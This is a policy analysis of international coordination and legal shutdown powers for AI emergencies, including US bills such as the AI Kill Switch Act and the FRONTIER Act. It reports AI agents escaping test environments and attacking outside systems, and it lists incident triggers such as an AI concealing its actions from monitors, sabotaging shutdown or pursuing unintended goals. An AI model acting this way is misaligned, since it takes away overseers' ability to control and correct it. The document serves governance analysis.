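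The effect of the closures on the virus depended on what governments did at home. A 2020 study in *Science* by Matteo Chinazzi and colleagues estimated that closing off Wuhan delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by only three to five days, but cut the number of cases reaching other countries by almost 80% until mid-February. Even severe travel restrictions had a modest effect unless people also reduced transmission within each country. New Zealand did both and kept the virus out for long periods. Closing a border can therefore be sound, and most of the avoidable harm in Europe came from governments closing borders without warning their neighbours.

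### Bank guarantees and dollar swaps in 2008

On the night of September 29, 2008, the Irish government decided to guarantee almost everything that six of its banks owed, about €440 billion, or more than twice the country's yearly output. It did so without first reaching an agreement with other European governments. The guarantee gave savers elsewhere a reason to move their money to Irish banks. Britain, for example, protected only the first £35,000 of a deposit.

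Britain raised its deposit guarantee limit to £50,000 within days. Greece promised to protect all deposits, and on October 5 Germany made the same promise for private savings. Each guarantee put pressure on the next country to offer its own. Once every country had one, the guarantees gave little advantage in attracting deposits and left taxpayers responsible for far larger debts. European finance ministers agreed on a common minimum of €50,000 on October 7, and euro-area leaders agreed on a joint approach to rescuing banks five days later.

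Irish ministers had some excuse, because they believed that a large bank would run out of cash within days and no European rescue fund existed. But the guarantee made it hard to impose losses on the banks' lenders. Ireland needed emergency loans in 2010 and eventually put about €64 billion into its banks. Much of that money would have been needed to cover bank losses even with a narrower guarantee, but the government would have had more choices.

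Central banks did much better in the same weeks. European banks had borrowed dollars that they could no longer renew, and their own central banks could not print dollars. The US Federal Reserve therefore used swap lines, which work in three steps:

1. The Federal Reserve gives dollars to a foreign central bank and receives that bank's currency at the market exchange rate.
2. The foreign central bank lends the dollars to its own commercial banks, and bears the loss if one of them fails to repay.
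3. On an agreed date, the two central banks reverse the exchange at the original rate, and the foreign central bank pays interest.

The Federal Reserve opened swap lines with 14 central banks, and in October 2008 it removed the limit for the largest ones. The outstanding total reached about $580 billion that December, and the Federal Reserve lost nothing on them. The lines also served American interests, since desperate foreign banks would otherwise have sold US assets or driven up the cost of borrowing dollars. Central banks had used such swaps since the 1960s and did not need a legislature to approve them. Countries without a line did not get this help, so the success was partly one of coordination among countries that mattered to the United States.

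The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, first met in November 2008. In London the following April, they announced a $1.1 trillion package and tripled the lending resources of the International Monetary Fund to $750 billion, although some of the money was not new. The leaders also promised to avoid new trade barriers, but World Bank researchers found that within a few months 17 of the 20 members had introduced measures that restricted trade. Even so, there was no repeat of the tariff war of the 1930s.

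Chatham House attributes the successful coordination of 2008 to four conditions: the harm hit all major economies, experts understood the cause, institutions already existed, and a few people had the authority to act fast. This doesn't easily explain the Irish guarantee, which happened in the same crisis under largely the same conditions. Incentives explain the difference better, because a currency swap benefited both central banks, while a deposit guarantee drew money from neighbouring countries.

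### Early notification after Chernobyl

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on September 26, 1986, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl, and it took effect a month later. It covers accidents that release, or may release, radioactive material across a border in amounts that could matter for safety abroad. The country where the accident happened must notify the states that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), of the accident's time, place and nature. It must then give those states the information they need to protect their people.

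The speed was possible because the IAEA had issued voluntary guidelines on the same subject in 1985 and gave the superpowers a place to negotiate. The duty is also light, since a government does not have to close a reactor or open a plant to inspectors. Foreign instruments can detect a large release of radiation, so a government that keeps quiet risks embarrassment within days.

Detecting an accident does not always lead the responsible state to report it. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant. Russia denied that the plant was the source, and no state has ever reported the accident. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident has no penalty for states that fail to report.

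An AI incident would often be easier to hide than a radioactive cloud. If an agent escaped inside a company's network and did no visible damage, foreign governments would have nothing to measure. A similar agreement on AI would work best for incidents that other countries would soon notice anyway, because a government gains little by hiding them and can prevent a misunderstanding by reporting them first.

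### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A few days later, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced that they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House fact sheet described in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) agree on this. (The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, while China's statement uses the ordinary term.)

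The announcement left the details open. A fund manager quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would sit at each end of the channel. People close to the Chinese negotiators had similar questions. 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the November talks should settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly and with what information. It also called for consequences for failing to report, which the nuclear convention never had.

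Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* proposed different triggers for using the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested using it when an autonomous agent gains unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would produce earlier warnings but many more of them, and officials may stop reading alerts if few of them matter. A sensible compromise would be to send minor cases to technical staff and reserve calls between senior officials for attacks on hospitals, power grids or military systems.

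Triolo also pointed out that each government would need a domestic system requiring AI companies to report serious incidents before it could pass on warnings about them. The United States has only a partial system, because California doesn't have to forward the reports it receives under SB 53 to the federal government.

President Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Nine days earlier, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in a speech that the dialogue would include methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Bessent then told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans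 should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks includes what Bessent described. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had set their next AI dialogue for November 27.

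The best argument for the channel between Washington and Beijing is the risk of mistaken blame. The players in RAND's exercises could have mistaken a rogue AI's attack for an act of war by China. In that situation, a call from Beijing could matter a great deal if Washington had a reason to believe it.

A bare denial provides almost no evidence that an attack was an accident. Suppose officials think an attack is equally likely to be accidental or deliberate, and that a government would deny intent after every accident and after 95% of deliberate attacks. Its denial raises the probability of an accident only from 50% to about 51%. If the government also sends convincing logs of what the agent did, and could supply such logs after 80% of accidents but fake them after only 10% of deliberate attacks, the probability rises to about 89%. (These figures are also invented.) Logs may reveal how a model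 works or where a network is weak, so the two governments would have to agree in advance on what to send. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects such information.

A political dispute may also close the channel when the governments need it most. The US and Chinese navies and air forces have held regular safety talks under a 1998 agreement. The meetings stopped in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. In February 2023, while the talks were stopped, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

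The AI dialogue may be exposed to trade disputes in the same way. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead it, also lead the trade talks, and neither runs an agency that investigates cyberattacks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. A separate channel between technical teams would be easier to keep open during a tariff dispute. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. The two countries' armed forces have made some progress. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on November 2 and 3 (Global Times, *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*, 2026).

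The channel could therefore help in an assurance game by making each side more confident about what the other is doing. It can't solve a prisoner's dilemma, and there is little sign that either government intends it to. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows.

### What allied governments tell one another

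Allies share far more information than rivals do, but it passes through several organisations on the way. In 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal, and the developer that could best explain the agent's behaviour was in the United States. In a case like this, an Australian official might have to wait for the company to understand what happened and for American lawyers to approve the release of its records.

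Australia belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Members share a great deal of secret intelligence, but the recipient usually needs the originator's consent to pass it on. A warning could therefore reach Canberra within hours and still not reach Tokyo or Berlin. Governments would share less if they expected recipients to pass their secrets on, but the rule works badly when an AI system operates across many borders.

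Governments can also coordinate through their AI institutes. The American and British institutes tested new models together in late 2024, and about ten governments belong to an international network of such institutes. Testing a model together before release gives both governments some knowledge to use in an emergency. But a test report doesn't show what the model is currently doing, and the institutes mostly lack the authority to act. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give the institutes formal duties in a crisis and to draft, in advance, treaties that states could adopt quickly.

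A government may also tell its allies about a danger but not how it is about to respond. This matters if the response switches off a service they use. Allied governments had to react to such a decision in June 2026, when a US order took two Claude models offline. An hour's private notice would let an ally's hospitals move to a backup, but it would also slightly raise the risk of a leak.

Countries in an alliance can still open channels outside it. In November 2026, China and Australia agreed to hold their own dialogue on AI safety, governance and uses, according to UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制*. Australia might one day be able to pass messages between Washington and Beijing if the main channel failed, though the secrecy rules would limit what it could say.

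### When a pause moves activity abroad

Suppose that one country orders its companies to pause and the others do not. Some of the dangerous work may stop, while the rest moves to a place with weaker safeguards. Let s be the share of the world's risk that comes from the country that pauses, m the share of that activity that moves abroad, and k how risky the activity is after the move, compared with before. The pause reduces the world's risk by:

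s × (1 − m × k)

The research institute Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power in 2025, so 75% is a reasonable starting value for s, the US share of the risk. If no AI activity moved abroad, a US pause would reduce the risk by 75%. If 40% of the US activity moved and became one and a half times as risky, the reduction would be only 30%. If half of it moved and became twice as risky, the pause would not reduce the risk at all.

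If an emergency would be expected to cause a trillion-dollar loss, a $20 billion pause that reduced the loss by 75% would be worthwhile if the probability of the emergency was above about 2.7%. If the pause reduced the loss by only 30%, the probability would have to be above 6.7%.

Companies can already use computing power in other countries easily. Chinese companies can rent advanced chips in overseas data centres, which is why the Commerce Department's new restrictions cover them, AsiaOne reported. American companies could also rent capacity abroad unless the order applied to companies as well as machines. A government that controls the supply of chips can partly limit these moves, but each restriction gives the other side another reason not to cooperate.

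How much AI activity moves abroad depends on how long the pause lasts. Customers can switch to a foreign model in minutes, but moving research teams takes months and building a large data centre takes years. In a two-week suspension, mostly users would switch, and foreign developers would gain two weeks on their rivals, which is not much unless the race is extremely close. A two-year pause would give research teams time to move, and possibly give companies time to build data centres abroad.

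An American pause might slow foreign developers too, although opponents of a pause often assume they would continue at full speed. Foreign developers would slow down to the extent that they learn from American models and research, and a visible pause might convince a foreign government that the danger was real. Nobody has measured these effects for frontier models, so the evidence doesn't support a confident claim in either direction.

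### When coordination spreads a mistake

Coordination also has a serious drawback, because governments that follow one leader repeat its mistakes. Suppose that any government has a 20% chance of misjudging an alarm. If ten governments follow the same leader, there is a 20% chance that all ten will be wrong. If they judged independently, that chance would be about one in ten million, although on average two of them would still be wrong.

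Past emergencies support this objection. In 2010, European countries closed their airspace on the basis of one forecast and one international standard, so they all followed a rule that turned out to be stricter than engines required. In 2020, the World Health Organization advised healthy people against wearing masks in public until June, and many governments followed its advice. By contrast, China made its passengers safer by grounding the Boeing 737 MAX without waiting for the US regulator, although aviation regulators normally rely on the country that certified a plane.

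Governments can keep some of this independence by sharing evidence but judging it separately. If five governments each have an independent 20% chance of error and follow the majority, the chance that the majority is wrong is only about 6%. The improvement disappears if all five rely on the same developer's account. One or two of them should have their own copy of the logs, or their own laboratory, before the others treat agreement as confirmation.

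Separate national decisions take time, and they don't work if one country's choice undoes another's. If an AI agent is copying itself between data centres, a country that leaves its machines connected can reinfect the rest, so governments need to decide together, even though they risk all making the same mistake. But each country can decide for itself whether hospitals may keep using a model that has given some dangerous medical advice, and the others can learn from what happens.

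## Legal powers to restrict or shut down an AI system

Governments can stop a dangerous AI system together only if each has the legal authority to act at home. The European Union and China have rules that let officials tell a company to withdraw an AI model or suspend a service. The United States and Britain have no such rules, so their officials would have to use laws written for wars, trade disputes and natural disasters. Congress and California are considering new powers, but neither had passed any of the proposals described here by the end of November 2026.

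### Existing law

| Power | Who can order what | Trigger | Speed | Review | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | The Commerce Department can require a licence before foreigners get access to a model | A risk to national security or foreign policy | Immediate, by notice to one company | Very limited, though courts can hear constitutional claims | When the department lifts the control |
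| US economic emergency law | The president can block transactions in which foreigners have an interest | An unusual threat that comes largely from abroad | Immediate, once the president declares an emergency | Courts, which usually defer to the president | After a year, unless the president renews the emergency |
| US Defense Production Act | The president can put defence orders first and direct the use of materials, services and facilities | A need of national defence | Days | Courts, with wide deference | No fixed date |
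| California Emergency Services Act | The governor can use the state's police powers and take over private property | Disaster or extreme peril within the state | Immediate, once the governor proclaims an emergency | Courts | When the governor or legislature ends the emergency |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | A breach of the company's duties or a serious risk across the EU | Usually weeks or months; faster if urgent | EU courts, but a lawsuit does not automatically suspend the measure | No fixed date |
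| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Ministers can make almost any temporary regulation | A threat of serious damage to people, the environment or security | Hours, in principle | Parliament must approve within seven days of receiving the regulations; courts can overturn them | After 30 days, though ministers can make new regulations |
| China's emergency law | Governments from county level upwards can halt activities and restrict equipment and premises | A natural disaster, accident, public-health event or threat to public security | Immediate | Ordinary administrative appeals and lawsuits | When the danger is under control |

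Export controls are the fastest federal power in the United States, but they limit only what foreigners can obtain. They stopped Americans from using two Anthropic models in June 2026 only because the company could not verify its users' nationality, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Export controls also don't clearly cover a model that American staff run in their own company's data centre.

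The president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 only against a threat that comes largely from abroad, so it suits an attack by a foreign AI agent better than an accident in a Californian laboratory. The act also forbids the president to restrict personal communications or the exchange of informational materials. Federal judges relied on these exceptions in 2020 to block President Trump's orders against TikTok. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answers deserve the same protection, which would at least give a court a reason to delay an order restricting the chatbot.

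The Defense Production Act of 1950 is meant to make companies supply more, which is nearly the opposite of restricting them. A president might use it to take a data centre's computing power away from a dangerous model and give it to the armed forces, but this would require a very broad reading of the law. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them. The act has been more useful for gathering information. In 2023, President Biden used it in an executive order that made developers report on their largest models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

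Governors have broader powers, but only within their own states. California's Emergency Services Act lists cyberterrorism among the causes of an emergency and lets the governor take over private property if the state pays for it. That power might cover a data centre hosting runaway AI agents, but California's governor would have no authority over one in Virginia. The act sets no automatic end date for emergencies, and California's Covid-19 emergency lasted almost three years.

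### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

Companies that offer general-purpose models in the European Union have had legal duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and request that the company reduce a risk or withdraw the model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

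The usual procedure would be too slow for an emergency. If the Commission gave a company two weeks to supply documents, spent a month testing its model, and then allowed the ordinary minimum of 10 working days for a response, about two months would pass before the Commission requested the model's withdrawal.

On paper, the Commission could act within days. The AI Act requires it to test a model before requesting measures to reduce a systemic risk, but not before requesting a withdrawal. The Commission can also postpone the company's hearing if the danger is urgent. But the act has no separate emergency procedure, so officials would have to work out the details during the crisis, probably with little evidence beyond what the company had told them.

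The order would also have limited reach. A company could comply by withdrawing the model from Europe but still run it elsewhere, which would not stop an agent in an American data centre from attacking a European hospital. It is unclear whether the Commission could act against a model the company had never offered in Europe.

### Britain and China

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 defines an emergency broadly enough to cover AI incidents. The definition includes events that threaten many lives or disrupt supplies of money, energy, communications or health services. Ministers can make regulations when an emergency is about to occur, but the regulations must be proportionate, and ministers must believe that existing laws would be too slow or too weak. British governments have been reluctant to use this power and passed a separate law for Covid-19 instead.

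In an AI emergency, ministers could use the UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to order British data centres to stop running a model, or to order internet providers to block it. They could not order data centres in other countries to stop running it. Any offence their regulations create can carry at most three months in prison, and the act does not require AI companies to maintain a working off switch.

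Ministers might also learn of an incident too late to use their powers effectively, even if they can use those powers within hours. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued in *AI incident reporting* (2024) that the government lacked an up-to-date picture of AI incidents. It warned that regulators could miss malicious misuse and incidents in the government's own use of AI.

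China's emergency law has no separate category for AI incidents, so officials would have to classify one as, for example, an accident or a threat to public security. That choice affects which measures they can take. If several measures would work, the law says officials must choose one that does less harm to people's rights, and they must stop it once the danger is under control. But a Chinese company is much less likely than an American one to persuade a court to enforce such a limit against the government.

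Chinese regulators also have a more direct power under rules from 2023, which let them suspend a generative AI service if its provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. In 2025, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued a guide that divides incidents in generative AI services into four levels and advises companies on how to respond. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from the same year, discusses loss of control. Companies have no general legal duty to follow either document. Zhang and colleagues found that China was still developing concrete ways to prevent AI emergencies and warn of them.

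### Proposals in the United States

On July 23, 2026, members of both parties introduced two bills in the US House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) and the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925). Anthropic has drafted its own bill, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) describes recommendations for a state shutdown power that California published in November.

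| Proposal | Who could order what | Trigger | Speed | Review | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Homeland Security could slow or shut down a commercial AI system | An incident that has already occurred | Company must comply as soon as practicable | Department reconsiders within about a week; federal appeals court | No date |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use | A present or impending catastrophic risk | Immediate, if there is no time for notice | Hearing in the department; most court review only after a final order | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
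| Anthropic's draft (not introduced) | A federal judge could suspend a model at Commerce's request | An imminent risk of over 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Depends on the court | A judge decides before the suspension | Press reports mention no date |
| California's report (recommendations) | State officials could order a shutdown | An emergency in which a company fails to contain a dangerous system | Immediate | Courts, while the order is in force | No bill yet sets a date |

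### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would cover an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. The company must also offer the technology to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. These tests exclude developers that only publish models for download. They could also exclude a new company for months, because a company that released its first model in March would have no revenue from the year before, however much it had spent on training.

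Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, suspend particular accounts, cut off all users and shut the system down. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules. CISA would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as milder steps such as slowing the model or moving its users to an earlier version.

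The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The secretary would first have to determine that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- Something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
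- The system concealed its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system escaped control by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the condition on deaths and economic damage requires any harm. Read literally, the condition on loss of control might cover the incident in which a coding agent wiped a company's database, which Stix and colleagues would class as only a deviation. The main protection against an excessive order is that it must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

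The act is much stricter about timing, because the incident must already have occurred. In the earlier example, an alarm implied an 8.3% chance that an agent was spreading through power companies' networks, which made a $20 billion shutdown worth its cost. An official could not honestly determine on that evidence that an incident had occurred, so the act would not authorise the shutdown unless the agent had already done something else on the list.

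Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If a runaway agent's copies doubled every three days, there would be 32 times as many by the deadline. Officials could respond sooner if they learned of the incident another way, and the act would let them demand documents and testimony.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which officials would then check. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself and that the department would get no direct access to its servers.

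The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would remain in force. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The act sets no deadline for the court's decision and no end date for the order.

The maximum penalty for defying an order would be $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. A developer with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in about $110 million a day, so paying the penalty might cost it less than shutting down its main product. The European Union's maximum fine for the same developer would be $1.2 billion, equal to 60 days of the American penalty. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce an American order, which may deter a company more than the fine.

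The bill's main sponsor, the California Democrat Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu will join the House Democratic leadership in January. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects new Democratic majorities to press for AI safety laws but considers the outcome uncertain because a Republican will still be president.

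### Would the act have covered the July breach?

In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors claimed that their bill addressed the problems this incident had caused, but the bill's definitions make that doubtful.

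Under the bill, a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws. According to Roll Call, OpenAI said the breach occurred during an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced attacks, so the company could claim the exclusion. Officials could reply that the test ended when the agent escaped. The bill partly supports this reply because it defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could say that the agent was pursuing the goal its testers had set, although they presumably did not want it to attack another company.

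The agent used one of OpenAI's GPT models together with a model the company had not released. OpenAI would probably qualify as a covered company because of the models it sells, but nobody outside the company had paid to use the unreleased one. An order could reach that model only if the revenue test applied to a company's AI technology as a whole rather than to each model separately.

CISA could resolve the problem of unreleased models by rule, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year. It would have no such power over the definition of an incident, so Congress would have to narrow the testing exclusion, for example by lifting it when a system reaches computers outside the test.

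### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would remove the doubt about unreleased models by letting the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model's internal use and development as well as its release. But the danger would have to be greater. The bill defines catastrophic risk almost as California's SB 53 does, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage. To act after the July breach, the secretary would have had to find that further use of the model presented such a risk. The breach might therefore have fallen outside the FRONTIER Act because it was not catastrophic, and outside the other bill because it was a testing accident.

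For larger dangers, the FRONTIER Act would allow action earlier than the AI Kill Switch Act because it requires only that the risk be "present or impending". The bill sets no minimum probability, but an 8.3% chance of a trillion-dollar loss could reasonably count as such a risk.

Orders under the bill would go through the following steps:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer gets advance notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too close.
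2. The developer has 10 days to apply for a hearing. The department must decide within another 30 days, and it has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order ends after 45 days at the latest. The secretary can replace it with a final order only by making a full written finding.
4. The final order ends after 90 days. The secretary can renew it repeatedly, but only with a new finding each time.

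Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them or the danger passed. These rules resemble those for the Boeing 737 MAX's return to service and are much better than having no rules for how an order ends, as in the AI Kill Switch Act.

A developer could raise constitutional claims in court at any time, but no court could hear other challenges to a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. If the secretary let the provisional order expire after 45 days, courts might never hear those other challenges. If all its revenue came from the suspended model, the developer with revenue of $110 million a day could lose nearly $5 billion in that time.

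Penalties would reach $10 million per violation per day, and people who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid it by slightly changing the model and renaming it.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would stop them from using export controls to avoid the hearing. But officials could still restrict a model for other reasons, such as keeping technology from a foreign army, and courts would have to decide whether the stated reason was the real one.

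The secretary would also need staff who could judge the evidence. Outside auditors would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). But *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, criticises the bill for doing little to set up the office that would run the system.

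### Leaving the decision to companies or judges

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate in September 2026 to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent. The bill would require advanced AI models to have a kill switch but let companies decide when to use it. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that the requirement could apply to search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy replied that another study could cause more delay, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

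Paul's objection is a good argument for cost or capability thresholds like those in the House bills. A weakness of Kennedy's approach is that the company would bear most of the losses from a shutdown, while other people might bear most of the harm from running the model. Even an honest company might therefore wait too long. A tested switch would still be useful, whoever had the authority to order its use.

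Anthropic's draft AI bill would let a judge make the final decision on whether to suspend a model. If the Commerce Department found an imminent risk from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that had evaded its developer's control, it would have to ask the federal district court in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Anthropic called its proposals "sensible", but The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that the thresholds are high and that the draft comes from a company the bill would regulate.

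Requiring a judge's involvement need not be slow. Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, and in urgent cases they can do so without first hearing from the other side. A judge would also make it harder for a president to punish a company under the pretext of safety. However, judges have little experience estimating the risk from an AI model, and they might ask for stronger proof than officials can gather in a day. Anthropic's draft would work well in an emergency only if it let a judge act on preliminary evidence.

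### California's recommendations

California considered a shutdown requirement well before Congress did. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to build a kill switch. A year later, he signed the milder SB 53, which lets the attorney general seek civil penalties but does not authorize the state to order a shutdown.

Newsom changed his position after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and attacked outside systems. In September 2026, he told state agencies to recommend stronger measures, including a kill switch, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on November 18. Newsom had asked four outside experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield,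 who studies the law and governance of AI, to advise on it.

The report recommends letting state officials order an immediate shutdown, which would stay in force while a court reviewed it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would work. Jefferson Public Radio describes the power as a last resort for when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. A law with that condition would need a short deadline for the company to respond, or the company could delay an order by promising to act.

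Developers would also have to demonstrate that they could shut down their models. They would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. If a runaway agent's copies doubled every three days, there would be about 1.6 times as many after 48 hours and 32 times as many after 15 days. The state would also expand the list of incidents that companies must report, which matters because SB 53's threshold is high. CalMatters notes that advocates want the reporting requirement to cover more incidents like the recent hacks.

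The report also recommends that the state be able to cap the use of AI to design more advanced AI, even when there is no emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). A lasting cap needs a different justification from an emergency order, because lawmakers have time to debate it.

Legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7, but Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, may have different priorities. A bill passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, or immediately if two thirds of each house voted to treat it as urgent.

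### Free speech and fair procedure

Millions of people use chatbots to write, find information and discuss politics, so shutting one down restricts lawful speech along with dangerous conduct. American courts are especially suspicious of orders that stop speech in advance. A president could also misuse a shutdown power against a company whose chatbot criticised him, and the company might give in long before a court ruled on the order.

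The AI Kill Switch Act is more exposed to this objection than the FRONTIER Act. Its orders have no end date, and the department would have to explain them to Congress but not to the public. Information that companies submitted would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws. Users could therefore lose a service for months without learning why.

The sponsors point to the bill's graduated measures, which would let officials slow a model or block certain accounts before shutting it down. Lieu's office also argues that the government needs "clear authority and process", and describes the Commerce Department's use of an export law in June as awkward. This is a strong reply, because if officials will act in an emergency anyway, a law written for the purpose can give companies protections that export controls lack. But the bill has few of those protections, so the argument supports it only if Congress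 adds them.

The Supreme Court has allowed governments to act first and hold a hearing afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a law that let inspectors close dangerous mines immediately, partly because owners could get a quick decision on temporary relief. In 2025, it upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, despite its effect on users' speech. These cases suggest that a short, narrow order against a dangerous model would probably survive a court challenge. They offer less support for a 45-day order that is exempt from ordinary court review, or for one with no end date.

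### Federal and state authority

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure of catastrophic risks. Trahan's summary lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law as examples of the statutes the act targets. States could still enforce general laws and regulate how people use AI.

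State shutdown orders are not among the three areas, and the rule that makes the federal procedure exclusive applies only to federal officials. California might therefore keep the power to shut down a model but lose the incident reports it would need to decide when to use that power. Congress should decide openly whether it wants states to have it.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes opponents of an earlier draft, who argued that it "blocks responsible state laws" and favours a few rich companies. States can act when the federal government does not, as California did with SB 53. If Congress replaced their laws and the federal office then proved weak or reluctant, there might be nobody able to act in time.

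Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who introduced the bill with Trahan, replied in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* that it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers clear rules. Trahan has since moved towards the critics' position. According to Broadband Breakfast, her November 19 summary describes a revised bill that would replace only state laws that are less protective than the federal one. She had not published the revised bill by November 26. Lieu, who would also accept federal rules only as a minimum, is drafting a separate bill on testing and disclosure.

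A federal minimum would suit audits and reports better than shutdown orders. A developer can satisfy two reporting laws by following the stricter one, but it can't both run and stop the same model. Suppose California orders a company to shut down a model that Texas hospitals depend on. Federal officials who wanted the model to keep running would need a valid order to override California's. Without one, the company might cut off the Texas hospitals because of a decision that neither Texas nor Congress had made.

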